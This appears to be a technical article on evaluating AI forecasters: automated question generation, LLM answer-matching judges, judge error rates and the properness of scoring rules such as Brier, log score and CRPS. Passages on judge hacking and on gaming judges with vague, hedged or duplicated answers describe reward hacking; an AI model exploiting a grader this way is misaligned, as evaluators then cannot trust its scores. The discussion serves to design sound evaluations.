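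Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write the questions instead. They started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. For each text, an agent with web search proposed up to seven questions, and another agent added precise resolution criteria. This produced 14,073 questions. More agents then checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically, and the team kept only those with top marks on all three checks. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 yes/no questions about events between October and December 2025. Many use thresholds, such as whether battery-electric cars would make up at least 6.5% of new registrations in Italy in November.

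In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed. To check the results, an expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. Three of these had no valid answer, which implies that about 96% of all the questions were sound. The agents had made four mistakes, which implies an accuracy of about 95%.

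Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions, twice the estimated rate for the automated ones. The sample was small, however, and the 95% interval for the automated rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same. A question that can be resolved can still be poor. Other expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions, rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and considered another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

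Two of the three invalid questions relied on sources that didn't publish the necessary data. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong track records, describes the same fault in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. When it tried having AI write questions, the AI relied on data that didn't exist and wrote ambiguous criteria.

The resolving agents had the most trouble confirming that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got this wrong, because a lack of search results doesn't prove that nobody was added. Confirming that requires searching the sanctions database, which most current agents do badly.

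Wrong resolutions worsen scores most for forecasters who were confident and right. In two of the four mistakes, a question was resolved yes when it should have been no, or the reverse. At that rate, a forecaster with perfect foresight would have a Brier score of 0.02 instead of 0, while the score of one who always said 50% would not change.

Bosse and colleagues used the questions to test five models:

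| Model making the forecast | Model doing the research | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

About 29% of the questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who gave every question a 29% probability would have scored 0.207. All five models beat that, and within each family the more capable model did better, as expected if the questions measure forecasting skill. FutureSearch, the company behind the pipeline, has since released a benchmark of 1,417 yes/no questions about the same months.

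### What the list gives away

Chandak and colleagues object that a list supplies candidates the forecaster would otherwise have to think of, as in the Ukrainian question. It can also reveal the rough size of a number. One of the automated questions was whether US measles cases in 2025 would reach at least 2,000. Somebody who knew nothing about measles could guess that the total would be near 2,000, since there would be little point in asking otherwise. Three of the four options in the temperature question were in the top 10, which suggests that the question's author expected a hot March.

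Research on multiple-choice tests supports this. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites studies in which models exploited the answer options, and notes that a model may choose correctly just by finding the least wrong option.

Their second objection is that a guess on a yes/no question is right half the time, but always guessing no does better, because most such questions resolve no. A model that always answered no would have been right on 71% of the automated questions, and on 67% of the yes/no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. Lucky answers matter less in evaluation than in training, because proper scores reward a forecaster for beating the base rate and luck averages out over enough questions.

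Topic choice is also a problem for evaluation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which shares two authors with Chandak and colleagues' paper, points out that ForecastBench's questions lean heavily towards security and defense. ACLED supplied 3,150 of the 5,948 questions in the original bank. Karger and colleagues reduced this imbalance by drawing equally from each source in every round, but many questions still resemble time-series prediction because they follow rigid templates. Good Judgment adds that its clients mostly need forecasts with several outcomes or a continuous range, which ForecastBench doesn't test.

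Using only news articles as a source biases the questions, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. In OpenForesight, nearly 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are locations.

Some of the same researchers later took a middle approach in *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the questions open but lets agents name up to five outcomes, each with a probability. It uses the list score derived from Resin's work. The best agent's top answer was right only 25% of the time, so lucky guesses are much less of a concern than on yes/no questions. The drawback is that a language model has to decide which answers match.

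### Training on yes/no and free-text questions

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether training on closed questions helps with open ones. They trained three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, each on a different set of 20,000 questions: yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold, free-text questions made from Forbes articles, or an equal mix of both. They tested each version on their 207 free-text questions from the Guardian, using the repaired Brier score, and on yes/no questions from Metaculus.

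| Training questions | Free-text score (higher is better) | Yes/no forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | starting point |
| 20,000 yes/no | 0.004 | improved |
| 20,000 free-text | 0.086 | did not improve |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | improved |

Training on yes/no questions barely improved the free-text forecasts, while training on a mix of yes/no and free-text questions improved both. A model can therefore get better at yes/no questions without getting much better at coming up with answers, and a benchmark with only yes/no questions could miss the difference between the two skills.

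The test doesn't prove that the format was responsible, because the sets also differed in source and age. Manifold's users write many questions about their personal lives, while Forbes covers business and public events. The Manifold questions also went back five years, so the model may already have known some outcomes, and recalling an outcome is poor practice for forecasting. Writing each event as both a yes/no question and a free-text question would isolate the effect of the format.

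## Deciding when two answers name the same outcome

Scoring a free-text forecast requires deciding whether the answer names the outcome that occurred. "Yuliia Svyrydenko" and "Yulia Svyrydenko" are the same person. "A Ukrainian politician" is a true description of Ukraine's new prime minister, but it is too vague to be a useful forecast. Canonicalization means reducing different wordings, units or roundings of one outcome to a single form before scoring, and researchers disagree about how to do it.

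Some evaluations compare answers using a program with strict rules. *Forecast-Dojo*, for example, accepts only exact copies of its labels. This takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it works badly when forecasters write their own answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, asked two language models general-knowledge questions and had people grade the answers. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

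The alternative to exact matching is answer matching, in which a second language model, the judge, compares the two answers. Chandak and colleagues use it for OpenForesight. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic grading in model training, describes a trade-off in which exact matching tends to reject right answers and model judges tend to accept wrong ones.

### How answer matching works

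Much of the same team had already tested the method on exam questions in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which also includes the judge's instructions. The procedure has four steps.

1. **The question's author supplies a reference answer.** For the Ukrainian question it is "Yulia Svyrydenko".
2. **A program extracts the forecaster's final answer.** The judge doesn't see the reasoning. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, also removes the reasoning, so that a long text can't drown out the answer.
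3. **The judge compares the answer with the reference.** It receives the question, the reference and the answer. The answer must cover everything in the reference, but it can use different words or give more detail. "Labrador" matches "dog", but "dog" doesn't match "Labrador". Numbers have to agree to within 1%.
4. **The judge returns 1 for a match or 0 for no match.** The instructions tell it not to assess whether the answer is correct, only whether it matches. The scoring rule then treats this number as the outcome.

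The forecasting version requires strict matching but allows differences in capitalization and common aliases, so "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton".

The reference answer makes the judge's task much easier. The exam study used Scott's π to measure agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On competition math problems, where a program can verify the answers, DeepSeek-v3 scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. A judge about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the reference. The reference matters even more for judging forecasts, because without it the judge may not know what happened.

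Most exam questions have answers in words, so two of the researchers hand-graded about 800 responses from each of two science and general-knowledge tests. They then kept only questions that had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without options. On these, the better judges agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. The filter removed many questions about law, psychology and history, so the result doesn't show that judges can handle questions with several defensible answers. OpenForesight avoids most such questions by requiring a unique answer.

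Chandak and colleagues judged forecasts with the small model Qwen3-4B during training and the larger Llama-4-Scout during testing. The two gave the same verdict about 97% of the time. The researchers also graded answers to their 207 Guardian questions by hand and agreed with the judges in more than 95% of cases. The forecasting models were right on about 40% of these questions, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right about 60% of the time. The 97% agreement between the two judges is still high when corrected for chance, with a Scott's π of about 0.94.

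They used different judges because a model trained against one judge can learn to write answers that this judge wrongly accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on math problems using rewards from judges that saw no reference answer. The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. A reference should make a judge harder to fool, but the exam study didn't test this. Changing the judge for the final test helps only if the two judges don't have the same weakness.

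### What judge errors do to a forecast

Suppose the judge rejects 3% of right answers (its miss rate) and accepts 3% of wrong ones (its false-match rate). If a forecaster believes that an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the chance that the judge accepts it is

$$0.97\,p + 0.03\,(1-p) = 0.03 + 0.94\,p.$$

| Chance that the answer is right | Chance that the judge accepts it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
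| 2% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 12.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 97.0% |

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe for the event being scored. Here that event is the judge accepting the answer, so a forecaster who thinks an answer has a 2% chance of being correct, but a 4.9% chance of being accepted, does best by reporting 4.9%.

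A forecaster who ignores the judge's grading mistakes never loses more than 0.0009 points per question on average under the repaired Brier score for single guesses. The loss is larger under the log score. On the yes/no question of whether the judge will accept the answer, stating 2% instead of 4.9% lowers the score by 0.015 on average, and stating 0.1% instead of 3.1% lowers it by 0.077. A forecaster who states 0% will eventually score minus infinity because the judge mistakenly accepts a wrong answer.

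False matches also inflate accuracy on hard questions. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions right, a judge that accepts 97% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones will accept 97 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Measured accuracy is then 12.4% instead of 10%, and more than a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model gets 400 right, measured accuracy is 40.6%, and only about 4% of the accepted answers are wrong.

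An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them on average. The repaired score equals $2qy - q^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $s$ be the judge's verdict, and replace $y$ with

$$\hat{y} = \frac{s - 0.03}{0.94}.$$

A match then counts as 1.032 and a rejection as −0.032. Right answers average $0.97 \times 1.032 - 0.03 \times 0.032 = 1$ and wrong ones average 0, so reporting honest confidence again gives the best expected score. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every kind of answer.

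### Errors that favor one forecaster

Judges tend to err more in one direction, either too strict or too lenient. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark of how well models remember their users, compared two judges. About 64% of one judge's errors scored an answer too low, while about 77% of the other's scored one too high. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges, and for the best three, 60–65% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers.

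A judge that compares answers with a reference may reject correct ones if the reference is incomplete. In a second test, Feng and colleagues had people check the facts in 400 answers. A yes/no judge that saw only the reference answers accepted 2.7% of the wrong answers but rejected 19.8% of the right ones. In their earlier tests, most wrongful rejections came from gaps in the references. At these rates, if a forecaster gave answers with 90% confidence and was right 90% of the time, the judge would accept only 72% of them, making the forecaster look badly overconfident. These were general-knowledge questions, and forecasting questions with a single official answer should have fewer gaps. The reference can also be wrong, as a few of the automated question resolver's answers were, and even a perfect judge would then score some answers incorrectly.

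Wrongly rejecting a correct answer hurts confident forecasters most. Suppose two forecasters both correctly name Svyrydenko, one at 100% and the other at 72%. Their yes/no Brier scores should be 0 and 0.08. If the judge wrongly rejects the answer, the scores become 1 and 0.52, and the more confident forecaster falls well behind. The gap between them moves by 0.56, twice the difference in their confidence. Feng and colleagues show that a grading error shifts the gap by this amount in general, so it has no effect on the comparison when both forecasters state the same confidence.

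The way answers are matched can reverse a conclusion. In their first test, Feng and colleagues had models state a confidence in each answer, then compared several ways of adjusting those confidences. On 141 new answers, the adjustments that had done best under exact matching were 0.239 Brier points better than the original confidences when graded by exact matching, but 0.103 points worse when graded by people. Exact matching had rejected many right answers, and each of those errors favored the less confident forecast. In a repeat with new questions, the human-graded difference was only 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero.

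*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* uses three judges from different companies and takes the majority verdict. If each judge were wrong 3% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. But a valid answer missing from the reference list affects all three judges at once. The benchmark's developers found some of these omissions by noticing that many models gave the same valid synonym. Answers that many models give but the judges mark wrong are worth checking by hand in forecasting too.

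Leaving out the answers a judge can't decide on doesn't solve the problem either, because most of them may be correct. For some of the judges that Feng and colleagues tested, 79–89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. The choice of judge can also change a published score. *Checking the Checkers* found that the same training method scored differently in papers that used different graders, and it recommends always naming the grader alongside the result.

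### Why vague answers pay

Under the repaired score, an honest guess has an expected score of $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance that the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts vague answers, a forecaster can raise this chance without knowing anything more. Here are the expected scores for a forecaster who gives Svyrydenko 50% and Denys Shmyhal 30%:

| Answer | Chance that it is true | Expected score if the judge accepts it when true |
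|---|---|---|
| Yulia Svyrydenko | 50% | 0.25 |
| Svyrydenko or Shmyhal | 80% | 0.64 |
| A Ukrainian politician | 99% | 0.98 |

A scoring rule that works correctly rewards the most probable statement the judge will accept, so the judge has to reject statements that are too broad.

The published instructions rule out "a Ukrainian politician", because the answer must contain at least as much information as the reference. They are weaker against "Svyrydenko or Shmyhal", since they let an answer include additional possible correct answers. That is reasonable on an exam, where a question may have two right answers, but it lets a forecaster hedge without penalty. Chandak and colleagues list vague answers and multiple answers among the ways to game a judge that the exam study didn't test.

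The simplest remedy is to state the answer format in the question, as OpenForesight's question-writing instructions require. A question about a date must specify whether the answer should be the year, the month and year, or the full date. The instructions' example about a Nobel Prize that several people might share requires all their names. The researchers also checked their test questions by hand and rejected any with more than one reasonable answer, such as one asking which company invested in a firm that had several new investors.

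The judge also needs a rule for answers that name several candidates. Feng and colleagues' own grader, which outputs a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, gives such answers about 0.25. If that number replaces $y$ in the repaired score, "Svyrydenko or Shmyhal" is worth at most about 0.06, compared with 0.25 for "Svyrydenko" alone.

Another check is to compare the answer with outcomes that didn't happen. If the judge accepts "a member of the government" as a match for Svyrydenko, it should also compare the phrase with Shmyhal. An answer that matches both is too vague, regardless of which outcome occurred.

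The opposite problem, too much detail, is less serious. If the reference is "July", the judge should accept "15 July" even if the event happened on the 25th. The forecaster gains nothing from the extra detail, because "July" would have scored at least as well. A reader who sees the answer marked correct might still think the forecaster got the day right.

### Merging duplicates in a list

Aliases cause more trouble when a forecaster can name several answers. The list score adds twice the probability given to the right answer and subtracts the square of every listed probability. Suppose a forecaster gives Svyrydenko a 50% chance and has no idea who else might win. They could list her once, or list "Yulia Svyrydenko" and "Yuliia Svyrydenko" as two answers. The expected score depends on how the grader treats the two spellings:

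| Report | Every matching entry counts | Only the first match counts | Grader merges duplicates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry at 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two spellings at 25% each | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Two spellings at 50% each | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning. If every matching answer counts, listing her name twice at 50% each doubles the expected score from 0.25 to 0.50. The stated probabilities add up to 100%, so checking the total wouldn't catch the repetition. Listing ten spellings of her name at 10% each would raise the expected score to 0.90. That list would score 1.9 if she won, although a list without duplicates can score at most 1.

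Counting only the first match stops forecasters from gaining by repeating an answer, but it lowers the score of a forecaster who accidentally splits a 50% probability between two spellings. Merging adds the probabilities of all entries that name the same outcome and scores the total. Two spellings at 25% become one entry at 50%, and two at 50% become one overconfident entry at 100%, so forecasters again do best by reporting their honest probabilities.

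The grader has to merge wrong answers as well as right ones. If it only checks for entries that match the reference, a forecaster can list Shmyhal under two spellings at 15% each instead of once at 30%. If Shmyhal is wrong, this cuts the penalty from 0.09 to 0.045. It is safest to merge the list before looking at the outcome. A list of five answers needs ten pairwise comparisons.

Vague entries can make merging impossible. "Yulia" could match both "Yulia Svyrydenko" and "Yulia Tymoshenko", which can't be merged with each other. The grader should therefore reject overly vague entries before merging.

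The same problem arises when an evaluator asks a model the question many times and counts the replies. Suppose 20 replies contain "Yulia Svyrydenko" seven times, "Yuliia Svyrydenko" five times and "Denys Shmyhal" eight times. Shmyhal is the top answer at 40% if the evaluator counts each spelling separately, but merging the two spellings of Svyrydenko puts her first at 60%.

### Units, tolerances and revised data

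Whether two expressions count as the same answer can depend on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of $1 + 3.14$ and $1 + \pi$. In forecasting, if revenue is \$4.6 million, "4.6" is right when the question asks for millions of dollars and wrong by a factor of a million when it asks for dollars. A question should therefore state its unit, and a program can then convert the answers more reliably than a judge.

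The 1% tolerance in the exam instructions, which divides the difference between two numbers by their average, doesn't suit every quantity. For a vote of 262, it accepts anything from 260 to 264. If a judge applied it to years, 2045 would match 2025, because the difference of 20 is just under 1% of 2035. Whether two answers match also depends on the unit. Forecasts of 20°C and 22°C differ by 9.5%, but in kelvin they are 293.15 and 295.15, which differ by 0.7% and would match. A benchmark with numeric questions could set the tolerance in each question's own unit, or ask for a full distribution.

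Official figures also change after publication. A statistics office might first report that an economy grew by 2.0%, then revise this to 2.4% a few months later. A question asking whether growth will reach 2.2% would resolve no on the first figure and yes on the second. If one benchmark resolved the question before the revision and another after it, they would score the same forecast against opposite outcomes. The resolution criteria should specify which release counts, for example the first estimate or the figure shown on a particular date.

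Scoring against the first estimate gives a quicker result, but forecasters then have to predict the office's early errors as well as the economy. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about final growth has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and the first estimate differs from the final figure by an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The forecast for the first estimate should then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$. A forecaster who submits a standard deviation of 0.4 loses about 0.06 of log score on average, even though their view of the economy is sound.

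### Rounded outcomes are intervals

A published figure of 1.2% doesn't mean exactly 1.2%. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, treat a value reported as 1.2 as the interval from 1.15 up to, but not including, 1.25. The log score is then the logarithm of the total probability that the forecast gave to the interval. With $F(x)$ as the forecast probability of a value of $x$ or less, on a continuous scale, this is

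$$\ln\big(F(1.25) - F(1.15)\big).$$

Scoring the density at exactly 1.2 instead would reward forecasters for knowing how the office rounds. Suppose two forecasters each give a 30% chance to a published figure of 1.2. One spreads the 30% evenly over the interval from 1.15 to 1.25, for a density of 3, and the other puts it in a spike 0.001 wide at 1.2, for a density of 300. The second gets a log score 4.6 higher, even though both gave the published figure the same probability. The interval formula gives both $\ln 0.3 = -1.20$.

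The approach also works when a source gives only a limit. If a health agency reports "more than 1,000 cases", the forecast's score is the logarithm of the total probability it gave to values above 1,000. Yan and colleagues use it for drug tests that show only that a concentration exceeds the highest one tested, and for programs that hit a time limit before finishing.

For a language model that writes numbers digit by digit, this total is easy to compute. The probability that the vote count lies between 250 and 290 doesn't require the probabilities of all 41 numbers. Every count from 250 to 289 starts with 2 and has a second digit from 5 to 8, which leaves only 290 to add:

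$$P(2)\,\big[P(5\text{ to }8 \mid 2) + P(9 \mid 2)\,P(0 \mid 29)\big].$$

If the model gives 80% to a first digit of 2, 60% to a second digit from 5 to 8 and 10% to a 9 after that 2, and 20% to a 0 after 29, the total probability is $0.8 \times (0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.496$.

Yan and colleagues used this calculation to train language models, and tested it on artificial data with a known true distribution. About a tenth of the training values were exact, and the rest were rounded or gave only a limit. When they trained on the interval probabilities, the error between the model's forecasts and the true distribution was 56% lower than when they discarded the inexact values, and 76% lower than when they replaced each one with a single representative number. A model trained on representative numbers learns to predict those numbers, such as the midpoints of rounding intervals.

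CRPS needs a similar adjustment for rounded outcomes. It scores the forecast at every threshold, but nobody can tell from a published 1.2 whether the true value was above 1.18. The evaluator can instead use only the thresholds where the rounded value changes, such as 1.15 and 1.25. This gives the ranked probability score with one bin for each published value.

Numbers that look different can also be close. Yan and colleagues point out that 0999 and 1000 are neighbors but differ in every digit. Comparing digit by digit would make 0999 seem more similar to 0099 than to 1000, because 0999 and 0099 share three digits, even though they are 900 apart. CRPS avoids this mistake because it depends on the distance between the values.

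## Combining scores from questions of different size and difficulty

CRPS is in the units of the question, so two equally good forecasts can have very different scores. If a forecast is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the answer falls exactly at its center, the CRPS is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right) = 0.234\,\sigma.$$

A forecast of vehicle deliveries with a standard deviation of 10,000 would score about 2,337, and a forecast of the gasoline price with a standard deviation of \$0.10 would score about 0.023, if each were centered on the outcome. A plain average of the two depends almost entirely on the deliveries score. Missing the gasoline price by a dollar, or ten standard deviations, would add about 0.92 to the total, the same as missing the deliveries by about 150 vehicles.

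### Errors relative to the uncertainty

*Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) defines local scale invariance by how much a score penalizes small errors. If a quantity has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a forecaster gets them wrong by $t r_1 \sigma$ and $t r_2 \sigma$, then for small $t$ the smooth scores discussed here are worse on average than for a correct forecast by about $s\,t^2$. A score is locally scale invariant if $s$ is the same for every $\sigma$. The log score has this property, but CRPS does not, because its $s$ grows in proportion to $\sigma$.

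The definition compares losses rather than scores, because a rule that gave perfect forecasts the same score at every scale would have to ignore sharpness.

Bolin and Wallin's example has two normally distributed quantities, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The table shows the expected loss when a forecaster misplaces the mean of one of them by half a standard deviation. The last column uses their scaled version of CRPS.

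| Quantity with the mistake | CRPS | Log score | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Standard deviation 1 | 0.070 | 0.125 | 0.062 |

Under CRPS, the penalty for a mistake of two standard deviations on the first quantity is 0.097, slightly less than the 0.100 for a mistake of 0.6 standard deviations on the second. Under the log score, the penalties for the same mistakes are 2 and 0.18. A model that is much worse on the first quantity can therefore get a better average CRPS by being a little better on the second.

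The scaled CRPS divides the average distance to the answer by the average distance between two draws from the forecast, then adds a penalty for spread. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, as for CRPS, it is

$$\frac{E|X-y|}{E|X-X'|} + \tfrac12 \ln E|X-X'|.$$

To see why it is proper, let $D$ be the average distance between two draws from the report and $D_Q$ the same for the forecaster's true beliefs. Because CRPS is proper, the expected distance from the report to the answer is at least $\frac12(D + D_Q)$. The expected penalty is therefore at least

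$$\tfrac12 + \frac{D_Q}{2D} + \tfrac12 \ln D,$$

which is smallest when $D = D_Q$. An honest report reaches that minimum, $1 + \frac12 \ln D_Q$.

Changing the unit adds the same constant to every forecaster's scaled CRPS, as it does with the log score, so the gaps between forecasters stay the same. Unlike the log score, the scaled CRPS can be computed from samples alone. But if a model gives the same answer in every run, $D$ is zero and the score is undefined. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to $D$ inside the logarithm, but leave open how to choose the constant.

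On 500 simulated series whose volatility changed over time, the log score and the scaled CRPS ranked the true model above a slightly wrong one about equally often, and CRPS did so considerably less often. In a model of pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, removing about 20 of the busiest segments halved the average CRPS.

Weighting questions by size is sometimes right. If the questions ask how many people in each county will catch a disease, equal weight per county would make each person in a small county count for more than each person in a large one. A health agency that has to supply medicine would probably want errors counted in people. By contrast, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) argue in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that accuracy matters equally in places with heavy and light rainfall, because both have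 built infrastructure to suit. Size can only be a sensible weight if the questions share a unit, since an error in vehicles can't be added to an error in dollars.

### Which divisors keep a score proper

Most evaluators keep CRPS and divide it by something that reflects the size of the question. This leaves the score proper if the divisor is fixed before the forecast. If it depends on the outcome, it usually doesn't. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues note that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper unless the weight is constant. To see why, let $w_i$ be the weight when outcome $i$ happens. A forecaster who believes $q_i$ and reports $p$ expects

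$$\sum_i q_i\, w_i\, S(p, i).$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected score of someone who assigns probability $q_i w_i / \sum_j q_j w_j$ to outcome $i$. Since $S$ is proper, reporting that distorted belief gives the best expected score.

In its analysis of 88 resolved numeric questions about AI, Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 before computing CRPS. The score stays proper because the organizer sets the range in advance. The same is true of the fixed ranges that Lee and colleagues use for FreeCiv. The rescaled CRPS is the average Brier score over all thresholds in the range. On these questions, a flat forecast scored 0.172 and the community's forecast scored 0.096. On 64 yes/no questions about AI, always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the community scored 0.207.

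Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on the numeric questions. That comparison depends on how wide the ranges were, because a wide range includes many thresholds that are far from any plausible answer and so are easy to forecast. If the range for vehicle deliveries is 200,000 wide, the forecast above scores 0.012, and doubling the range halves that score.

Dividing each score by the true value makes the scoring rule improper. Suppose a count will be 100 or 300 with equal chance. The weights are 1/100 and 1/300, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a 75% chance of 100 instead of 50%. Time series researchers often use a milder version, the normalized average CRPS. *Diffusion Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the sum of all the CRPS values in a dataset divided by the sum of the absolute true values. One outcome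 hardly changes a large total, so the incentive to misreport is small.

Su and colleagues say that this division keeps variables with large values from dominating the average. It does make datasets easier to compare, but within a dataset every variable has the same divisor, so vehicles would still outweigh gasoline in the average. The divisor also depends on where zero falls on the scale. A temperature of 20°C is 293 kelvin, so the same forecast would get a score about 15 times smaller in kelvin.

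**The score of a simple baseline.** *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for probability distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. It divided each model's average CRPS by that of a statistical estimate based on five randomly drawn records. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.17 on health statistics, slightly worse than the five-record estimate, and 2.42 on wages.

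Ratios like this are a form of skill score, which measures a forecast against a reference. Bolin and Wallin warn that skill scores are in general improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the reference's score also depends on the outcome. On a range from 0 to 1, a flat forecast has a CRPS of 0.083 if the answer is in the middle and 0.333 if it is at either end. Dividing by the flat forecast's CRPS therefore gives an answer in the middle four times the weight of an answer at either end. A forecaster who believes the middle and the upper end are each 50% likely would get the best expected score by reporting 80% for the middle.

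Renda and colleagues divide one average by another instead of averaging a ratio for each question, so this distortion should be small, but the statistics with the largest numbers still count most within each domain. Renda and colleagues also report how often o4-mini's central estimate was closer to the truth than the baseline's, which doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. On health statistics, o4-mini's estimate was closer 74% of the time, although its CRPS ratio was worse than 1.

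Subtracting a reference score is safer than dividing by it. Metaculus's baseline score subtracts the score of a flat forecast. The forecaster can't influence that score, so subtracting it doesn't change which forecast is best to report.

### Caps, geometric means and rankings

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Key*, tested models on 71 forecasting tasks that came with useful text, such as a notice that a cash machine would be out of service. Their score gives half the weight to the time steps that the text is about and half to the rest, adds a penalty for forecasts that break a stated limit, and uses a scaling factor to make the tasks comparable. *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, which used the same benchmark, gives the factor as one divided by the range of the true values, averaged over the instances of a task. Williams and colleagues call the score proper, which is true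 if the factor is treated as a constant for each task.

They also cap each score at 5 so that a few huge misses don't dominate, but the cap breaks properness. Suppose the answer, in scaled units, has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 20.

| Report | Plain CRPS | CRPS capped at 5 | Distances capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 0, 10% on 20 | 1.80 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 100% on 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

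The numbers are expected scores, and lower is better. With the capped score, the forecaster does better by ignoring the 10% risk, because a miss scores 5 either way. The last column uses a remedy from Bolin and Wallin, who cap the distance between any two values inside the formula, including two draws from the forecast, and prove that the resulting score is proper. The cap has to be the same for every forecast, so questions with very uncertain answers get less weight.

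Even with the cap, large misses affected the results of *Context is Key*. GPT-4o had the best average rank across tasks, 4.4, but Mixtral-8x7B, with a different prompting method, had a better average score (0.262 against 0.274) despite an average rank of 8.5. One of GPT-4o's bad failures was on a task that involved scientific notation.

Scale invariance doesn't prevent this problem. In another of Bolin and Wallin's examples, one model's forecast of a first quantity is right and ten times sharper than another model's. Both models miss a second quantity by more than five standard deviations. The log score ranks the vaguer model higher, because its slightly wider curve for the second quantity reduces the penalty for the miss a little.

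*LLM as Forecasting Planner* takes the geometric mean of the errors in nine domains. One time-series model had a squared error of 0.035 on economic data and 169 on food-aid data, so an ordinary average would mostly measure food aid. With a geometric mean, halving the error in either domain lowers the total by the same 7%. This is reasonable for averages over many forecasts, but taking the geometric mean of single scores would be a mistake. On a coin flip, always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Always saying 99% gives 0.0001 half the time and 0.98 the other half, but the geometric mean is only 0.01 because the nearly perfect scores outweigh the terrible ones.

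Other evaluators convert scores into wins. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, rated 23 forecasting systems on a mixture of multiple-choice and numeric questions with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from head-to-head results. Wins have no unit, so they are easy to combine across question types, but the ratings mostly don't reflect the size of each win. One system had a relative error of 4.15 on numeric questions, while all the others had errors between 0.74 and 1.11. Its rating was 40.7, barely below the 41.6 of a system with an error of 1.11. Counting wins is also not a proper scoring rule. If an event has a 60% chance and the opponent says 60%, a forecaster who says 61% wins 60% of the time, while one who honestly says 60% only ties.

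### Easy and hard questions

Yes/no questions have no units, but their scores still differ because some are harder. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test with 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin flips, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster therefore gets the better average, although the first has removed all the uncertainty about the rare events.

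The log score gives the two forecasters more similar gains. If the second forecaster reaches a Brier score of 0.15 with calibrated forecasts of 82% or 18%, it gains 0.22 per coin flip, while the first gains 0.20 per rare event. Under the Brier score, the second gains 0.10 and the first gains 0.05.

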